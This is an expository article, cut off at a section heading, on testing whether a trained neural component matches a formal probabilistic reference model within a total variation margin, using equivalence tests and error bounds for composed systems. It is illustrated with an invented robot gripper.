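# Testing whether a learned component matches a formal reference model within a distance bound

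## The learned component, the reference model and the test

Testing a learned component against a reference model is a statistical procedure for deciding whether a neural network behaves enough like the part of a formal probabilistic model that it replaces. The test is needed because engineers verify a system by proving properties of its model. For example, a model checker is a program that takes a system's states and transition probabilities and computes the probability that a safety property holds, such as a car stopping before it reaches an obstacle. The result is exact for the system as described. If a trained network then replaces one part, the transition probabilities change, the new ones are unknown, and the earlier result no longer applies.

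Robotics has recent examples of such a swap. *Neural Robot Dynamics* (Xu, Heiden and colleagues, 2025) keeps a physics simulator's collision detection but replaces its dynamics and contact solvers with a network. One motive is speed. *FlashNeRD* (Ataei, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) reports a successor up to 55 times as fast as an optimized version of that network. Another motive is that users can fine-tune a network on recordings of a real robot, whereas a conventional simulator gives them only a few physical parameters to adjust. But the network's errors accumulate, because each prediction becomes the input to the next. For a cart with a one-metre pole hinged to it, *Neural Robot Dynamics* reports an average position error of 0.2 millimetres over 100 simulation steps and 33 millimetres over 1,000. Whether 33 millimetres matters depends on what someone proved with the original simulator and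 how much error the proof allows.

Proving the property again with the network in place is still very hard when the network reads camera images. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) call it an open question how to build a checkable model of such a component that provably contains all its behaviour, and they use data instead. Their model of an automatic braking system replaces each uncertain probability with an interval wide enough to contain the true value "with high probability", but not with certainty. They also point to earlier work that treated measured error frequencies as exact. The true system can then lie outside the model, and the checker may pass an unsafe system.

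Sampling can establish closeness only with high probability. Suppose the reference model never drops an object and the network drops one in every 1,000. The chance of seeing no drop in 1,000 trials is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. With 2,995 trials it falls to about 5%. *Lecture 11*, a set of course notes on distribution testing, uses coin tosses to show that distinguishing a probability of zero from a probability of ε takes on the order of 1/ε draws. No finite number of draws brings the chance of a miss to zero, and a rare enough fault will almost certainly escape any practical test. Passing a test can therefore be very good evidence of closeness, but it doesn't prove it.

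### Stochastic maps

The network and the part it replaces are both stochastic maps, which are rules that give a probability distribution over outputs for each input. Fritz (2019), in *A synthetic approach to Markov kernels*, uses the term "Markov kernel" and lists "stochastic map", "channel" and "conditional distribution" among the near-synonyms. *Stochastic Neural Network Symmetrisation in Markov Categories* (2024) uses "stochastic map" and "Markov kernel" interchangeably.

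With finitely many inputs and outputs, a stochastic map is a table with a row for each input and a column for each output. No entry is negative, and every row sums to 1. An ordinary function is the special case where each row has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The two robot networks above are ordinary functions, since the same recent history always leads to the same prediction. A network that draws its output at random, or whose input includes sensor noise that the model leaves out, spreads its probability over many columns.

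The learned component is the trained network under test, treated as a stochastic map. The reference model is the trusted stochastic map it is compared with, which may be given as a formula for the probabilities, a sampler (a program that produces random outputs), or both. The test does not check the reference model itself, so if a physics model uses the wrong friction, a network that copies it faithfully will reproduce the error and pass.

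Joining two stages of a system amounts to a sum. Write f(y|x) for the probability that the component outputs y on input x, and g(z|y) for the probability that the next stage then produces z. The combined map is

$$(gf)(z|x) = \sum_y g(z|y)\, f(y|x).$$

A proof about the formal model applies to sums like this one that use the reference model's f. The network uses a different f, so the proof holds for the network only if the difference between the two functions is within whatever margin the proof allows. This is why the test should measure the size of that difference.

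A reference model need not cover every input. A model of rigid bodies in contact, for example, has no trustworthy row for a wet sponge. The standard way for engineers to record such limits is to annotate each component with assumptions about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs, as Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*. When an input violates the assumptions, there is no row to compare with, so the test gives no result. Peper and colleagues add that such inputs occur in practice, because image-reading networks are fragile when the surroundings change after deployment.

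### The gripper

An invented example with round numbers is a robot gripper that picks up an object and sets it down. The inputs are 100 grasp settings, for instance ten finger openings combined with ten grip forces. The output is the object's resting pose, given by three coordinates, say two for position and one for rotation. Each coordinate is divided into 100 bins, which makes a million output cells. Two poses in the same cell count as equal, so the bin width already determines which differences the test ignores.

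The reference model is a physics model that the engineers trust. Its output is random because friction and the object's starting position vary. The learned component is a network trained to stand in for it. Each can be written as a table of probabilities with 100 rows, one per setting, and a million columns, one per possible outcome. Nobody can read the network's table off its weights, and each run produces an outcome in only one cell, so even 10,000 runs at a setting reach at most 1% of the cells in that row. Comparing the tables cell by cell would take far too many runs. To work with far fewer, a test needs a single number for how far apart two rows are.

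### Total variation distance

The usual number is the total variation distance, or TV. For two distributions P and Q over the same outputs it is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event, where an event is any set of outputs. Canonne (2023), in *Topics and Techniques in Distribution Testing*, gives the definition together with a second form that is easier to compute:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A \,|P(A) - Q(A)| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|.$$

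TV lies between 0, for identical distributions, and 1, for distributions with no output in common. To see the two forms agree, lump the gripper's million cells into three outcomes at one grasp setting:

| Outcome | Reference model | Learned component | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright in the tray | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| On its side in the tray | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Outside the tray | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

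The differences add up to 0.20, and half of that is 0.10. The event with the largest gap is "not upright", which has probability 0.30 under the reference and 0.40 under the component, also a gap of 0.10. The sum is halved because both columns sum to 1. If the component gives one outcome less probability, it must give others more, so the plain sum counts every difference twice, as Daskalakis, Xia and colleagues (2018) explain in *Lecture 10*.

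Lumping cells together can hide differences but can't create them, so the TV over the full million cells is at least 0.10 and may be far higher. This is an instance of the data processing inequality, as stated by Canonne, under which no processing of the output, random or not, increases TV. The inequality also makes TV useful for carrying a proof over from the reference to the network. Suppose the engineers have proved that, with the reference at a given setting, the object ends up outside the tray with probability at most 0.01, and the network's TV from the reference at that setting is at most 0.02. With the network in place, the probability is at most 0.03. The same allowance of 0.02 holds for every other event, including ones nobody thought to list and ones that depend on what a later stage does with the pose. A system that calls the component many times accumulates error with each call,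 so the allowance per call has to be smaller. Because the bound is absolute, it is weak for rare events. If the proven figure were 0.0001, a TV of 0.02 would allow a failure rate 200 times as high.

TV also determines how well someone can tell P from Q by looking at a single output. In a game from *Lecture 11*, one player secretly tosses a fair coin to choose between P and Q, draws one output from the chosen distribution, and shows it to a second player, who has to say which distribution it came from. The second player's best strategy wins with probability 1/2 + TV/2. In the table above that is 0.55, barely better than guessing, and the player achieves it by answering "component" whenever the object is not upright. To see why no strategy does better, note that any fixed rule for a single output amounts to a set S of outputs on which the player answers "component". The rule's false alarm rate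 is P(S) and its miss rate is 1 − Q(S), so the two add up to 1 − (Q(S) − P(S)), which is at least 1 − TV. Random rules average over fixed ones, so they can't do better. A component at small TV from its reference is therefore hard to detect from one output, and a tester has to draw many.

If the network and the simulator are both deterministic, the total variation (TV) distance at an input is 0 when their outputs agree and 1 when they differ, however small the difference. Binning the outputs helps a little, because nearly equal outputs often fall in the same bin.

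Papers differ on whether to include the factor of one half. Without it, the sum is the ℓ1 distance. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) uses the names TV and ℓ1 interchangeably but sets its thresholds in ℓ1. From here on, distances are in TV, which is half the ℓ1 distance, so an ℓ1 threshold of 0.2 appears as 0.1.

### Errors, power and confidence

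A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim about the distributions that the tester rejects only when the samples would be improbable if it were true. A Type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, and a Type II error is keeping a false one. Which error is dangerous depends on the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is that the network and reference are equal, a Type I error means rejecting a good component and a Type II error means accepting a bad one. If it is that they differ by at least some margin, these consequences are reversed.

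Power is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when it is false, or 1 minus the Type II error rate. A test has no single power, because a null hypothesis can be false in many ways. If the reference never drops an object, as in the earlier example, a test can reject equality at the first drop. With 2,995 trials, this test has a power of 95% against a network that drops one object in 1,000, but only about 26% against a network that drops one in 10,000. Any claim about power therefore has to include the size of the discrepancy that the test is meant to detect.

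By Canonne's account, which he admits is simplified, classical statisticians first fix the Type I error rate and then try to get as much power as they can, often relying on results that hold as the number of samples goes to infinity. Researchers in distribution testing, the branch of computer science that supplies most of the sample counts, instead put one limit δ on both error rates and seek guarantees at a finite number of samples. They customarily set the limit at 1/3, but this is only a convention, and a tester can reach the lower rates that safety work needs by repeating the test. Running a test with the 1/3 limit on 18 ln(1/δ) separate batches, rounded up, and taking the majority verdict brings both error rates down to δ. For δ = 0.01 that means 83 batches, though other methods often need fewer samples.

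Confidence is a probability over the random choice of data set. Peper and colleagues call a model statistically sound if it contains the true system with probability at least 1 − α over that choice. So if engineers report with 95% confidence that the gripper network is within 0.05 of its reference, their procedure would give a correct bound at least 95% of the time if repeated with fresh samples. This is different from a 95% probability that this particular network is within 0.05, which would require a prior belief. Peper and colleagues do use a prior when they ask how likely their model is to still fit in a new environment.

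### What the tester has to work with

The number of samples a test needs depends first on whether the tester knows the reference model completely or only through samples. In identity testing, the tester knows one distribution completely and has only samples from the other. *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* (2017) defines the task as follows: given a known Q and samples from an unknown P, distinguish P = Q from TV(P,Q) ≥ ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where TV is the total variation distance. The sample complexity is the number of samples necessary and sufficient to do this. *Faster Algorithms for Testing under Conditional Sampling* (2015) distinguishes identity testing from closeness testing, in which the tester has only samples from both distributions.

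For the gripper, the task is identity testing if the physics model gives a probability for each of the million cells, and closeness testing if the model is a simulator that the engineers can only run. Closeness testing is never easier than identity testing, because anyone who has the probabilities can also use them to generate samples. Canonne and colleagues call the comparison of two unknown distributions "equivalence testing", but statisticians use that term for a test whose null hypothesis is that the distance is at least the margin.

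All these definitions concern a pair of distributions, which for a stochastic map means one row of the table. A sample complexity of 10,000 therefore means 10,000 runs at one grasp setting. Covering all 100 settings at that rate takes a million runs, while using the same million on setting 17 alone would estimate that row very precisely but leave the other 99 untested. The number of runs per input and the number of inputs must therefore be chosen separately. A deterministic network needs only one run per input, so only the number of inputs remains to be chosen. Xu and colleagues averaged their errors over 2,048 trajectories from random starting states, which gives a good estimate of typical drift from similar states. That average can stay low even if the network is badly wrong on a few starting states, and it doesn't measure error on kinds of starting state that the random draw never produces.

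## Stating what a pass must show

The tester has to decide what a pass at an input should mean before deciding how many runs to make there. A common choice is an exact-match test, whose null hypothesis is that the component and the reference are equal. The component passes whenever the test fails to reject that hypothesis. Such a pass does not show that the component is close to the reference, because a test can fail to reject when it has too few samples.

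### Failing to reject equality

Suppose a tester fixes one grasp setting and records only whether the gripper drops the object. The reference model's formula gives a drop rate of 10%. The component's true drop rate is 15%, but the tester doesn't know this. With only two outcomes, the TV distance is the difference between the drop rates, 0.05.

Suppose the tester makes 100 runs and limits the Type I error rate to 5%. If the component equalled the reference, the number of drops would have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. Four or fewer drops would have probability 2.4%, and 17 or more would have probability 2.1%, so the test can reject equality on those counts and stay within its limit. The component passes if it produces between 5 and 16 drops, which has probability

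$$\sum_{k=5}^{16} \binom{100}{k}\, 0.15^k\, 0.85^{100-k} \approx 0.67.$$

So the test passes this component about two times in three, even though it drops half as many objects again as the reference.

More runs solve this problem, but they also make the test reject components that are close enough to the reference. With a million runs, the observed rate under equality has a standard deviation of only 0.03 percentage points, and the test rejects any rate outside the range from 9.94% to 10.06%. A component that drops 10.1% of objects has a 91% chance of being rejected, although its TV from the reference is only 0.001. If the engineers' proof allows a TV of 0.05, that component is 50 times closer than it needs to be.

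People who validate simulation models have had the same two problems. Robinson (2019), in *Testing Simulation Models Using Frequentist Statistics*, warns that tests of this kind can spuriously validate a model when there are too few data and wrongly reject it when there are too many. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, add that rejection is inevitable with enough data, since no model is exactly right. A trained network is almost never an exact copy of its reference, so the result of an exact-match test depends mostly on how much data the tester collected. This gives a developer who wants a pass a reason to collect very little.

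### Exact-match, tolerant and equivalence tests

One fix is to test for closeness instead of equality. Canonne and colleagues object that an exact-match test gives no guarantee for distributions that are close but not identical, and that modelling errors and imprecise measurements make exact equality unrealistic. They study tolerant tests, which use two distances, ε₁ and a larger ε₂. With probability at least 1 − δ, a tolerant test must accept if the TV distance is at most ε₁ and reject if it is at least ε₂. If the distance falls between ε₁ and ε₂, the test may accept or reject.

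For the drop rate, with ε₁ = 0.02, ε₂ = 0.05 and δ = 5%, about 1,400 runs are enough, and a component passes if its observed rate lies between 6.5% and 13.4%. A component that drops 12% of objects then passes 95% of the time, and one that drops 15% fails 95% of the time. One that drops 13.4% passes about half the time, and the test has no guaranteed error rate for it. Some gap between ε₁ and ε₂ is unavoidable, because the number of runs needed grows without limit as the gap shrinks to zero. Separating a rate of 14.99% from one of 15.01% with the same error rates would take about 35 million runs.

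An equivalence test makes the difference itself the null hypothesis. For a margin ε, the hypotheses are

$$H_0: \mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \ge \varepsilon \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: \mathrm{TV}(P,Q) < \varepsilon.$$

The component passes only if the test rejects H₀, so a Type I error now means passing a component whose distance from the reference model is at or beyond the margin. The tester can limit the probability of that error to 5% for any number of runs.

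| Test | Error it limits | Who bears the cost of too few samples |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-match | Failing a component equal to the reference | The user, because bad components pass |
| Tolerant | Failing a component within ε₁, and passing one at or beyond ε₂ | Either side, because neither limit need hold |
| Equivalence | Passing a component at or beyond the margin | The developer, because good components fail |

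BEBAC, a consultancy for studies that compare drug formulations, calls the Type I error of an equivalence test the patient's risk and the Type II error the producer's risk.

The three forms overlap. A tolerant test with ε₂ set at the margin is an equivalence test that also usually passes components within ε₁. Tolerance can require many samples when there are many output cells, as a later section shows. The exact-match tests of distribution testing also do more than the textbook version, because their sample counts limit the chance of passing a component at distance ε or more. A pass is then good evidence that the component is closer than ε, provided the tester drew that many samples. However, these tests guarantee a high chance of passing only for a component that matches the reference model exactly.

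Widening the null hypothesis from equality to "the distance is at most θ", which Liu and Gandy call robust testing, doesn't produce an equivalence test either. It keeps a component from failing over harmless differences when the sample is large, but the component still passes by default when there is too little data to reject the null hypothesis.

### Passing on an upper confidence bound

An equivalence test passes the component only if the upper confidence bound on its distance from the reference lies below the margin. In the drop example, the tester computes a 90% confidence interval for the component's drop rate, with a 5% chance of error at each end, and measures how far each end lies from 10%. The larger of those two distances is a 95% upper bound on the TV. The confidence is 95% rather than 90% because only one end of the interval can make the bound too small. If the true rate is above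 10%, this happens only when the upper end falls below the true rate, which occurs at most 5% of the time.

With 100 runs and a margin of 0.05, no result passes, because the tester must see 8 drops or fewer to rule out a true rate of 15% and 10 or more to rule out 5%. Even exactly 10 drops, a perfect match with the reference, gives an interval from about 5.5% to 16.4% and therefore an upper bound of 0.064 on the distance.

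With 500 runs, the component passes if it drops between 34 and 61 objects. A component at the margin, with a true rate of 15%, passes about 4% of the time, and one that matches the reference passes about 95% of the time. So roughly 500 runs are enough if the component is perfect. An imperfect one needs more, because the tester has to tell its true rate p apart from 15%. For a rate somewhat above 10%, the number of runs that gives a 95% chance of a pass is approximately

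$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\left(\sqrt{0.15 \times 0.85} + \sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)}{0.15 - p}\right)^2,$$

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail of a normal distribution. At 12% the formula gives about 1,400 runs, as in the tolerant test above, and at 14% about 13,400. Halving the gap to the margin roughly quadruples the cost. A developer can therefore save on testing by building a component well inside the margin.

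Extra data has opposite effects on the exact-match and equivalence tests. The table gives the observed drop rates that pass each test, with the margin still at 0.05.

| Runs | Exact-match test passes | Equivalence test passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% to 16% | nothing |
| 500 | 7.4% to 12.6% | 6.8% to 12.2% |
| 10,000 | 9.4% to 10.6% | 5.4% to 14.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 9.94% to 10.06% | 5.04% to 14.94% |

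At around 500 runs, the two tests happen to give nearly the same verdicts. The exact-match test is too lenient with fewer runs and becomes stricter than the use requires with more. As the number of runs grows, the range that the equivalence test accepts approaches the 5% to 15% allowed by the margin.

### Two one-sided tests

The standard equivalence test comes from drug trials. A company that wants to sell a generic drug has to show that the body absorbs it about as well as the original. In the 1980s many statisticians still argued for this by testing for a difference and failing to find one. They also required an estimated power of at least 80% to detect a difference that would matter, to guard against trials that were too small.

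*A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) showed that this safeguard doesn't work well. In Schuirmann's example, the limits are 20 units either way. An observed difference of 10 units passes when its standard error is 6 units, but fails when a more precise measurement reduces the standard error to 2. He also calculated the maximum chance of passing drugs that differ by the full 20 units. It rises from about 6% in a small trial to about 12% in a large one, and approaches 20% as trials grow. Many users had assumed it was 5%.

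His alternative uses two tests, one with the null hypothesis that the difference is at or below the lower limit, and the other that it is at or above the upper limit. The drug passes only if both tests reject at the 5% level, so the overall p-value is the larger of the two. Running two tests doesn't double the error rate, because a true difference can't lie beyond both limits at once. As Schuirmann notes, the procedure is equivalent to checking that a 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the limits, which is the calculation used above for the gripper.

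Small trials can easily fail this procedure even when the claim is true. In one insensitive design in Schuirmann's paper, two identical drugs have less than a 25% chance of passing. Hauck and Anderson had proposed a more powerful test, which uses the difference between the two p-values as its own p-value. Schuirmann rejected it with an example in which the p-values are 0.44 and 0.40. Neither half of the claim has real support, but the difference is 0.04, so the drugs pass as equivalent. He insisted that an inadequate study should have no chance of passing, and the gripper test with 100 runs meets that requirement because it cannot pass.

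The 5% limit is only as reliable as the calculation behind it. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) applies the procedure to average scores from repeated training runs. Because the variances are unknown and may differ, it treats the error rate as approximate and checks it by simulation.

### Validating simulation models

Forest scientists brought equivalence testing to model validation. In *Model validation using equivalence tests*, Robinson and Froese (2004) compared an empirical model of forest growth with a large set of field measurements. They argued that tests of "no difference" favour a model when power is low, and that an equivalence test puts the burden of proof back on the model. Early applications compared only averages. *A regression-based equivalence test for model validation* describes a test that also compares each prediction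 with its observation, because a model can get the average right while being wrong about nearly every tree.

In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) worked on a problem very close to testing a learned component against a trusted reference. They asked AI agents to build simulation models of factories and compared each one with a reference model they had written themselves. They ran each model 100 times and required the 90% interval for every target quantity to lie within a preset margin of 5% for throughput and machine utilisation, and 15% for waiting times and average contents. They also calibrated the criterion so that a correct model would pass at least 95% of the time, which protects the developer as well as the user. The main agent produced valid models in 93 of 108 attempts. Some of the invalid models built and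 ran without error messages but gave wrong answers, so checking only that the program runs would not have caught them.

Their criterion compares averages, and two factories can have the same average throughput while one stalls far more often. The average determines the whole distribution for a yes-or-no outcome such as a drop, but not for the gripper's million output cells. Even a pass on the drop rate doesn't show where the object comes to rest. An equivalence test for the full row needs an upper bound on a distance between whole distributions. Liu and Gandy build such tests with kernel distances, which a later section explains.

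No choice of null hypothesis protects against poor measurement. Suppose the camera that records drops misses half of them in both the reference simulator's runs and the component's. True rates of 10% and 15% then appear as 5% and 7.5%, and the distance shrinks from 0.05 to 0.025. With enough runs, the bad component passes. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) says that a drug trial that is poor at detecting differences makes treatments look more alike than they are. In a trial meant to show that one drug is better, the same flaw doesn't raise the chance of a false success. A tester can check for poor measurement by running components with known faults and seeing whether the measuring system registers those faults.

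### Is the margin arbitrary?

Someone has to choose the margin in an equivalence test, and that choice decides the verdict. A component at distance 0.04 should pass at a margin of 0.05 and fail at 0.03, and statistical theory can't determine which margin is right. The exact-match test also has an effective tolerance, which depends on the number of runs, as the table shows. Whoever sets the testing budget therefore chooses that tolerance without having to defend it, whereas an equivalence test makes the choice visible.

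The limits should also come from outside statistics. Schuirmann wrote that they should be set by experts in medicine and pharmacology, "not by the statistician!" For a learned component, they should come from the proof about the formal model. The next section works out how large the error can be before the proof's conclusion fails.

The engineers must fix the margin before they see the data. If they choose a margin of 0.08 after finding an upper confidence bound of 0.07, a pass is meaningless, since every component passes at some margin. They can still validly report that the distance is below 0.07 with 95% confidence. The European Medicines Agency also says that it is not good practice to define an arbitrary margin just because a trial of feasible size can achieve it. The sponsor should instead acknowledge that the trial can't show what the standard requires. If the engineers can do only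 100 runs at a grasp setting, they should report that 100 runs can't establish a distance below 0.05.

Liu and Gandy offer a way to compute a margin from the data when nobody can supply one. They choose it to give the test a set power, such as an 80% chance of passing a component identical to the reference. Applied to the drop rate, a rule like this gives a margin of about 0.09 with 100 runs and about 0.0009 with a million. These margins reflect how small a difference the samples can resolve, so they don't show whether the gripper is safe. With 100 runs, a component that drops nearly 19% of objects would still be within the margin.

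A margin fixed in advance can still be a poor one. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) examines language models that simulate how people respond to an intervention, and argues that the margin should come from the intended use. It also considers a simulation that doesn't respond to the intervention at all. Whether that simulation meets the criterion depends only on whether people's own response was smaller than the margin. The gripper criterion has the same weakness. With a margin of 0.05 and a reference that drops 3% of objects, a network that never predicts a drop is within the margin and should pass. Engineers can catch this before testing by asking whether a trivial component, such as one that always predicts the most common outcome, would meet the criterion.

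If the choice of margin is debatable, the report can show how much the verdict depends on it. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 percentage points to compare models and also gives results at 3 and 7. Publishing the upper confidence bound is more useful, because an engineer whose proof requires a smaller margin can then compare the bound with that margin.

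## Choosing a distance and setting the component's margin

To derive the margin from the proof, engineers first need a distance whose bounds imply something about the whole system. They can then calculate how much distance each use of the component may add before the proof's conclusion fails.

### What each distance guarantees

The main alternatives to TV are the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the Wasserstein distance. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities:

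$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖Q) between two output distributions P and Q is infinite if P gives any probability to an output that Q rules out, and swapping P and Q can change its value. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn P into Q, so it has the same units as the output, such as millimetres.

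Suppose the reference always sets the object down at the same point at one grasp setting, and the tester measures positions exactly instead of in bins. Component A always misses the point by 1 mm. Component B hits it 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise throws the object a metre away.

| Distance from the reference | A: always 1 mm off | B: 1 m off once in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| TV | 1 | 0.001 |
| KL(component ‖ reference) | infinite | infinite |
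| KL(reference ‖ component) | infinite | 0.001 |
| Wasserstein | 1 mm | 1 mm |

Perrone (2022) notes in *Markov Categories and Entropy* that a TV bound limits the change in the probability of any event and in the average of any score between 0 and 1. Component B can therefore raise the probability of any accident resulting from the throw by at most 0.001. For component A, TV is at its maximum, so it guarantees nothing, even if the tray is wide enough that a millimetre makes no difference.

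Random noise makes TV less strict. If both components scatter the object around their target with a standard deviation of 10 mm in one direction, a 1 mm shift gives a TV of only 0.04. A TV bound of 0.001 is still strict, because it allows a shift of only 0.025 mm.

The Wasserstein distance handles component A well. If a score changes by at most L per millimetre, its average changes by at most L times the distance. But an accident is all-or-nothing, so its probability can jump however small the distance is. A tester who accepts anything within 2 mm would pass both components, including the one that throws objects. Component A could also fail badly if the reference sets the object down half a millimetre inside the edge of a table and the component sets it down half a millimetre outside.

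Engineers can partly fix this by redefining how far apart two outputs are. If they count every thrown object as a kilometre away from every safe one, component B's distance rises to a metre, but they then have to list the dangerous outputs in advance. If they set the distance between any two different outputs to 1, the Wasserstein distance becomes TV.

Later stages can also enlarge a Wasserstein distance, but they cannot enlarge TV. If each use of the component can multiply a difference in its input by 1.5, an error at the first of ten uses can grow about 38-fold by the last.

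Halder and Bhattacharya (2011), in *Model Validation*, argue for Wasserstein distance over KL divergence when comparing a model's output with measurements, because KL is not a true metric, breaks down when the two distributions cover different outputs, and can be arbitrarily slow to estimate from samples. These are good reasons against KL, but they don't address the problem of rare accidents. They also place TV in two families of distances, one containing KL and the other containing Wasserstein and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a kernel distance that a later section relates to TV.

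KL gives the best guarantee for rare events. If KL(component ‖ reference) is at most 0.00002, an accident with probability 0.0001 under the reference has probability below 0.00017 under the component. Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), converts the same KL bound to a TV bound of 0.0032, which would allow an accident rate of 0.0033. But samples alone can't establish a KL bound. A component that gives a billionth of its probability to a cell with zero probability under the reference has infinite KL, and no practical test would detect this.

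TV is the best choice for the gripper because the gripper's output is random, the engineers have already divided that output into cells, and the proof concerns the probability of an event.

### How errors add through a system

In a two-stage system, the reference maps are f and then g, and the learned replacements are f̂ and ĝ. $g_y$ denotes the row of g at input y. We can bound the total error by replacing one map at a time, starting with the last.

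Replacing g with ĝ while keeping f means that both versions receive the same inputs y, with probabilities f(y|x). The probability of an event S at the output changes by

$$\Big|\sum_y f(y|x)\,\big(\hat g(S|y)-g(S|y)\big)\Big|\;\le\;\sum_y f(y|x)\,\mathrm{TV}(g_y,\hat g_y).$$

Now replace f with f̂, with ĝ already in place. The same map ĝ processes the output of f and of f̂, so by the data processing inequality the result changes by at most the TV between the rows of f and f̂ at x. Adding the two changes gives

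$$\mathrm{TV}\big((gf)_x,(\hat g\hat f)_x\big)\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}(f_x,\hat f_x)+\sum_y f(y|x)\,\mathrm{TV}(g_y,\hat g_y).$$

With k stages, the same procedure works backwards from the last. Let $\mu_i$ be the distribution of inputs that the reference's earlier stages send to stage i. Then

$$\mathrm{TV}(\text{reference system},\text{learned system})\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mu_i}\,\mathrm{TV}\big(f_{i,u},\hat f_{i,u}\big)\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max_u \mathrm{TV}\big(f_{i,u},\hat f_{i,u}\big).$$

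The first bound needs each component to be accurate only on average over the inputs that the reference's upstream part produces. A tester can generate those inputs by running the reference model, without assembling the system with its networks. The second, worst-case bound holds for any upstream part, but a large error on one input can make it too loose to be useful. Perrone's proof of the worst-case bound derives the averaged bound as an intermediate step. He also defines a conditional TV, which is the distance between the joint distributions of input and output. For a fixed input distribution it equals the average of the row distances, so the averaged error is a TV that a tester can estimate from input–output pairs.

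Replacing the first map first is equally valid, but the averages are then over inputs that the learned upstream part produces. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act from rewards, use both versions under the name "simulation lemma" to bound how much a policy's expected total reward can differ between a learned model and the true environment. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024) states the lemma as a sum over time steps, with each step's error averaged over the states reached at that step. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) measures the error in TV and averages it over the states and actions that arise in one of the two models.

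As the number of steps increases, the error in an expected total can grow faster than the error in a probability. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the error in total reward grows with the square of the effective number of steps, because an early error can change every later reward. This is why some methods run a learned model for fewer than ten steps at a time. With a TV of 0.001 at each of ten grasps, the probability of at least one drop changes by at most 0.01, but the expected number of drops can change by up to 0.001 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) = 0.055.

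Errors also add when components run in parallel. If two grippers work side by side with independent noise, replacing both changes their joint output by at most the sum of the distances between each gripper and its replacement. Engineers can draw any such system as a string diagram, in which boxes stand for stochastic maps and wires carry their inputs and outputs. Perrone studies these diagrams in Markov categories, an abstract setting with rules for running random processes in sequence or in parallel and for copying or discarding their outputs. He shows that the distance between two diagrams with the same wiring is at most the sum of the distances between corresponding boxes, with each box counted every time it appears.

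KL divergence has this property, but Perrone shows that the Tsallis divergence of order 2 (the chi-squared divergence) does not. In his example, the two stages have errors of 0.33 and 0.84, which sum to 1.18, but the combined system has an error of 1.25.

When the input determines which of two components runs, the worst-case error for a single input is the larger of their two distances, not their sum. This applies, for example, when a controller sends boxes to one gripper and bottles to another. *Quantitative Monoidal Algebra* (Lobbia, Różowski and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of parallel product and gives a complete set of rules for calculating TV between finite stochastic maps by manipulating diagrams. In principle, software could use rules like these to derive a system's error from how its components are connected.

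The cryptography paper *Parametric Iteration in Resource Theories* (Di Giorgio, Sobocinski and Voorneveld, 2025) treats two processes as equivalent if the distance between them approaches zero as a security parameter, such as the key length, grows. It proves that composition and iteration preserve this equivalence. A trained network has no such parameter and its error is fixed, so engineers need a numerical margin.

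All these sums assume that each stage's noise is independent of the others' once its input is known. A network that carries memory from one grasp to the next violates this assumption unless the tester counts that memory as part of the input.

### The margin for ten grasps

Suppose the gripper picks up ten objects in a sequence. The engineers have proved that, with the reference model, the probability of dropping at least one is at most 0.01. The required limit is 0.02. Replacing the reference with the network can raise the probability by at most the sum of the ten errors, so the sum must not exceed 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01. Dividing this equally among the ten uses gives a margin of 0.001 per use.

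The 0.01 doesn't have to be divided equally among the ten uses. If the first grasp is harder than the rest, its error can be 0.003 as long as the other nine add up to no more than 0.007. For the averaged bound, the tester can therefore pick one of the ten uses at random, draw an input from the reference's distribution for that use, and require the average TV over this mixture to be below 0.001. If the system contains a second learned component, the two have to share the 0.01.

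A margin this small takes many runs to test. If the ten grasps are alike, the reference drops about one object in 1,000 per grasp, and the margin allows the component to drop two in 1,000. Telling these rates apart with a 5% chance of error in each direction takes about 16,000 runs, which test only the drop rate and not the million resting poses. Engineers can reduce the number of runs by proving a stronger result about the formal model. If they could prove a drop probability of 0.005 instead of 0.01, the margin would rise to 0.0015.

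A 95% confidence bound on the component's error gives 95% confidence that the drop probability is at most 0.02. One bound covers all ten uses because they involve the same component. With three different learned components, each tested at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one bound is wrong could be as high as 15%. Each component would therefore need about 98.3% confidence for an overall 95%.

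The averaged margin is valid only for the inputs the tester averaged over. The same condition arises in work on causal models, which predict the effects of interventions. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) proposes that when one model simplifies another with error e, and a third simplifies the second with error e′, the combined error should be at most e + e′. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) proves such a bound for its own measure, but only if the interventions used to test each step have the distribution that the neighbouring step induces. For the gripper, an average over uniformly random settings would not support the margin if the upstream planner nearly always chooses the same few settings.

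### When the sum is pessimistic

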